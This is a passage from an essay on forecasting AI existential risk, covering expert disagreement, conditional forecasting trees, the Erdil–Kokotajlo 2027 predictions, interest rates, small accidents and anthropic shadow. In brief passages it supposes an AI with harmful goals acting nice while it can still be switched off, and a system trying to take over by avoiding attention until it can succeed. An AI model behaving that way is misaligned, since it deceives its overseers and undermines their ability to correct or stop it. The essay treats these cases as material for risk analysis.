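The groups disagreed more about what happens after such systems exist. Participants forecast when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Events by 2030 can reveal little about which date is closer to the truth. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) to a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or a severe loss of well-being because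 of AI. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it across the whole period.

The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) argues that we shouldn't expect one question to close a very large gap, because if such a question existed, the groups would already disagree less. Part of the gap may also come from how the questions were worded. Ryan Greenblatt commented that he considers extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome. He also asked whether AI would count as having replaced humans if people simply took advice from systems that served their interests.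 If participants gave different answers to that, some of the 405 years between the medians reflects different definitions rather than different expectations.

### Conditional trees

People usually choose forecasting questions because the events are interesting in themselves. McCaslin and colleagues tried to produce better indicators by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, at least 10% likely by some earlier date, that would raise this probability a lot, and estimated by how much. Next they assumed the event had happened and looked for a later one. This produced a conditional tree, a chain of events with a new probability of extinction at each step.

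The institute turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters rated them, and rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites for comparison.

| Question | Source | Share of the oracle's value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's basic rights or access to money | Interviews | 3.55% |
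| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | Website | 0.28% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | Website | 0.14% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the popular questions came from websites and weren't meant to be indicators of extinction. The raters spent no more than a minute on each question, and nobody will know whether they update as they said they would until the questions resolve.

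The second question in the table has thresholds that anyone could check, such as AI systems in some country freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. The question is one of four indicators that the public can now forecast on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

Even the direction of an update can be unclear. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this event happened as if it didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a warning might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in the adversarial collaboration, where the warnings involved deaths or serious damage, they would have made the concerned group less worried,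 mostly for the reason the reader gave. Forecasters should therefore write down which way and how far an event would move their forecasts.

The objection also confuses whether an event is a sign of danger with whether it causes danger. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the opposition is more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy tends to follow its victories even if its policies do no harm. Similarly, a high risk of extinction after an AI disaster would not show that the disaster raised the risk. A government choosing a policy needs to know whether it did, although someone who only wants to revise a forecast does not.

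Trees also make it easier to compare two people's reasoning. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question and filling in your own probabilities. If your answer is close to theirs, the original disagreement was probably about something the breakdown leaves out.

### What 2027 could show about Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil and Kokotajlo debated on Patel's podcast whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give a software-only singularity a high probability. Kokotajlo expects research to speed up a lot once it is fully automated, and thinks AI's weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of training data, would then disappear fairly quickly.

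Kokotajlo and Erdil each made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, and considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated. Erdil expects AI systems that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and robots that can do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

The table shows how a reader who starts with even odds between the two men's views should revise those odds after each result. Only Kokotajlo's figure for automated research is based on a probability he gave, and the other figures are guesses.

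| Prediction for 2027 | Chance on Erdil's view | Chance on Kokotajlo's view | Confidence in Kokotajlo's view if it comes true | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | 7% | 52% | 88% | 34% |
| Superintelligence | 5% | 40% | 89% | 39% |
| AI can beat any Steam game | 70% | 85% | 55% | 33% |
| Robots do simple chores at human speed | 70% | 75% | 52% | 45% |

Erdil's predictions about games and robots are poor tests of his disagreement with Kokotajlo, who presumably expects the same things. If the predictions fail, the reader should move towards Erdil's overall view even though he was wrong about these cases, because that view leaves more room for slow progress. The predictions also need resolution criteria. Steam sells tens of thousands of games, some of which have no ending, so a judge could pick 50 at random from those that do. For robots, the criteria need to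 specify the setting, because folding shirts in a laboratory is much less impressive than coping with an unfamiliar bedroom.

The first two rows overlap, since superintelligence in 2027 would probably require automated research first. If neither happens, that counts as roughly one result.

If 2027 passes without superintelligence, a reader's forecast for superintelligence before 2029 would change more than their opinion of the forecasters. Suppose Kokotajlo gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving before 2029, made up of 40% in 2027 and 20% in 2028, and Erdil gives it 20%, made up of 5% and 15%. A reader who gives the two views equal weight starts with a forecast of 40%. After a 2027 without superintelligence, the reader's confidence in Kokotajlo's view falls from 50% to 39%, while the forecast falls from 40% to 23%, mainly because only one of the two years is left.

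The two men also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice. By the test above, niceness is weak evidence. A system with good intentions might behave well 99% of the time, and one with harmful goals might do so 95% of the time while people could still switch it off, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.04 to 1. Tests in which a system believes that nobody can stop it would distinguish the two better, if researchers can make them convincing.

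Both men agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that society needs a plan in either case. The results of 2027 therefore hardly matter for deciding whether to make one, but they matter more for deciding when to pause AI development. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets offer evidence from people with money at stake. In a paper they first circulated in 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to pay more. In its simplest form, the relationship is

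r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.

Suppose, for example, that impatience is 1% a year, consumption normally grows by 2% a year, and γ is 1, which means an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The fair price of a bond that pays £1 in ten years is then about 0.905 times the average ratio of today's consumption to consumption in ten years, counting the ratio as zero in outcomes where humanity is extinct.

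| What investors expect within ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Normal growth | 3.0% |
| 5% chance that consumption rises tenfold | 3.5% |
| 20% chance that consumption rises tenfold | 5.0% |
| 50% chance that consumption rises tenfold | 9.2% |
| 20% chance of extinction | 5.3% |
| 20% chance that their own consumption halves | 0.4% |

Ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds paid roughly 2% between 2023 and 2025, so investors as a group evidently did not give explosive growth or extinction a 50% chance. But the example's rate for normal growth is a percentage point too high, and an error of that size could easily hide a 5% chance, which would add only half a point to the rate.

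Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the theory with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) tried a more direct test, using US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors lowered either their forecasts of consumption growth or the probability they assigned to extreme outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that each release convinced investors explosive growth was near. But there were few releases, and other news also moves bond prices.

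The last row of the table shows a more basic difficulty with using interest rates as evidence. If investors expect AI to take their jobs while other people collect the gains, they will save more and rates will fall. An economy could therefore be heading for explosive growth without high rates. Rates can also rise because governments borrow more or companies build data centres, so a rise wouldn't prove much by itself.

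Market prices may also adjust slowly. Someone who expects explosive growth in ten years can bet on higher interest rates, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. A bet on extinction pays only if other investors agree before it happens.

Low rates are mild evidence against an early transformation. If low rates were 60% likely with such a transformation coming and 90% likely without one, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 to 1 against it, and a reader who had given it a 50% chance should lower that to 40%.

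### Small disasters as indicators of large ones

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has long worried that accuracy scores work poorly for existential risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), he blames "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". He is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters ranging from those that cause a billion pounds in losses or a thousand deaths to those that kill 10% of the world's population. The smaller ones may well happen within a few years, so people can check those forecasts.

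In September 2026 the AI forecasters gave less than a 0.5% chance that AI would kill about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. They gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. These figures may be too low, because Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's researchers told the blog that asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the forecaster then raises its answers to all AI questions without working out what fast progress would lead to.

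Small disasters are most useful as evidence about large ones if their frequency falls steadily with size. For many hazards, the chance that an event kills more than x people is roughly proportional to x^−α. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least a thousand people happen once a decade. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity would kill about 830,000 times as many people. If α is 0.5, which is close to what the computer scientist Aaron Clauset found for wars between states, the chance of such a disaster is roughly 1 in 900 per decade. If α is 1, the chance is 1 in 830,000. Nobody knows α for AI, and a handful of accidents can't determine it.

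The largest AI disaster might also be unlike the small ones. Faulty software and criminals cause accidents of every size, but a capable system trying to take over would have a reason to avoid attention until it could succeed. A decade without accidents would therefore be weak evidence against a takeover. Suppose a thousand-death accident by 2030 had a 30% chance on a pessimistic view and 10% on an optimistic one. If it happened, that would favour the pessimistic view by 3 to 1, but if it didn't, that would favour the optimistic view by only 1.3 to 1. Accident counts also need adjusting for the number of AI systems in use, since twice as many equally safe systems will cause twice as many accidents.

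### Extinction leaves no observers

Anyone who looks at the historical record will find no human extinction in it, even if the risk was high, because extinction would have left nobody to look. This is an observation selection effect, and philosophers disagree about how much it weakens humanity's survival as evidence that the risk is low.

If civilisation had a 1% chance of dying out each year on 1,000 planets and a 0.01% chance on another 1,000, about 366 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safer ones would still have inhabitants after a century. The inhabitants of both kinds would see a record with no extinction. Someone who knows only that they live on a surviving planet can reason that 2.7 times as many of the survivors are safer planets, so survival is some evidence of safety. Others argue that an observer on either kind of planet was bound to see survival, which makes the likelihood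 ratio 1 to 1, so survival is not evidence of safety.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called the resulting blind spot the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) replied that the historical record isn't biased in this way. His position seems more natural for forecasts about the future. A forecast made today that humanity has a 90% chance of reaching 2050 gives survival a lower probability than a 99% forecast does, and anyone alive in 2050 can compare the two.

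On either account, surviving a century can change a reader's odds by a factor of at most 2.7 in this example, and surviving a decade by at most 1.1. The anthropic shadow also distorts the record of near misses that would usually have killed everyone. Smaller disasters, such as the thousand-death accidents in the risk outlook, leave almost all observers alive, so we can count them without this problem.
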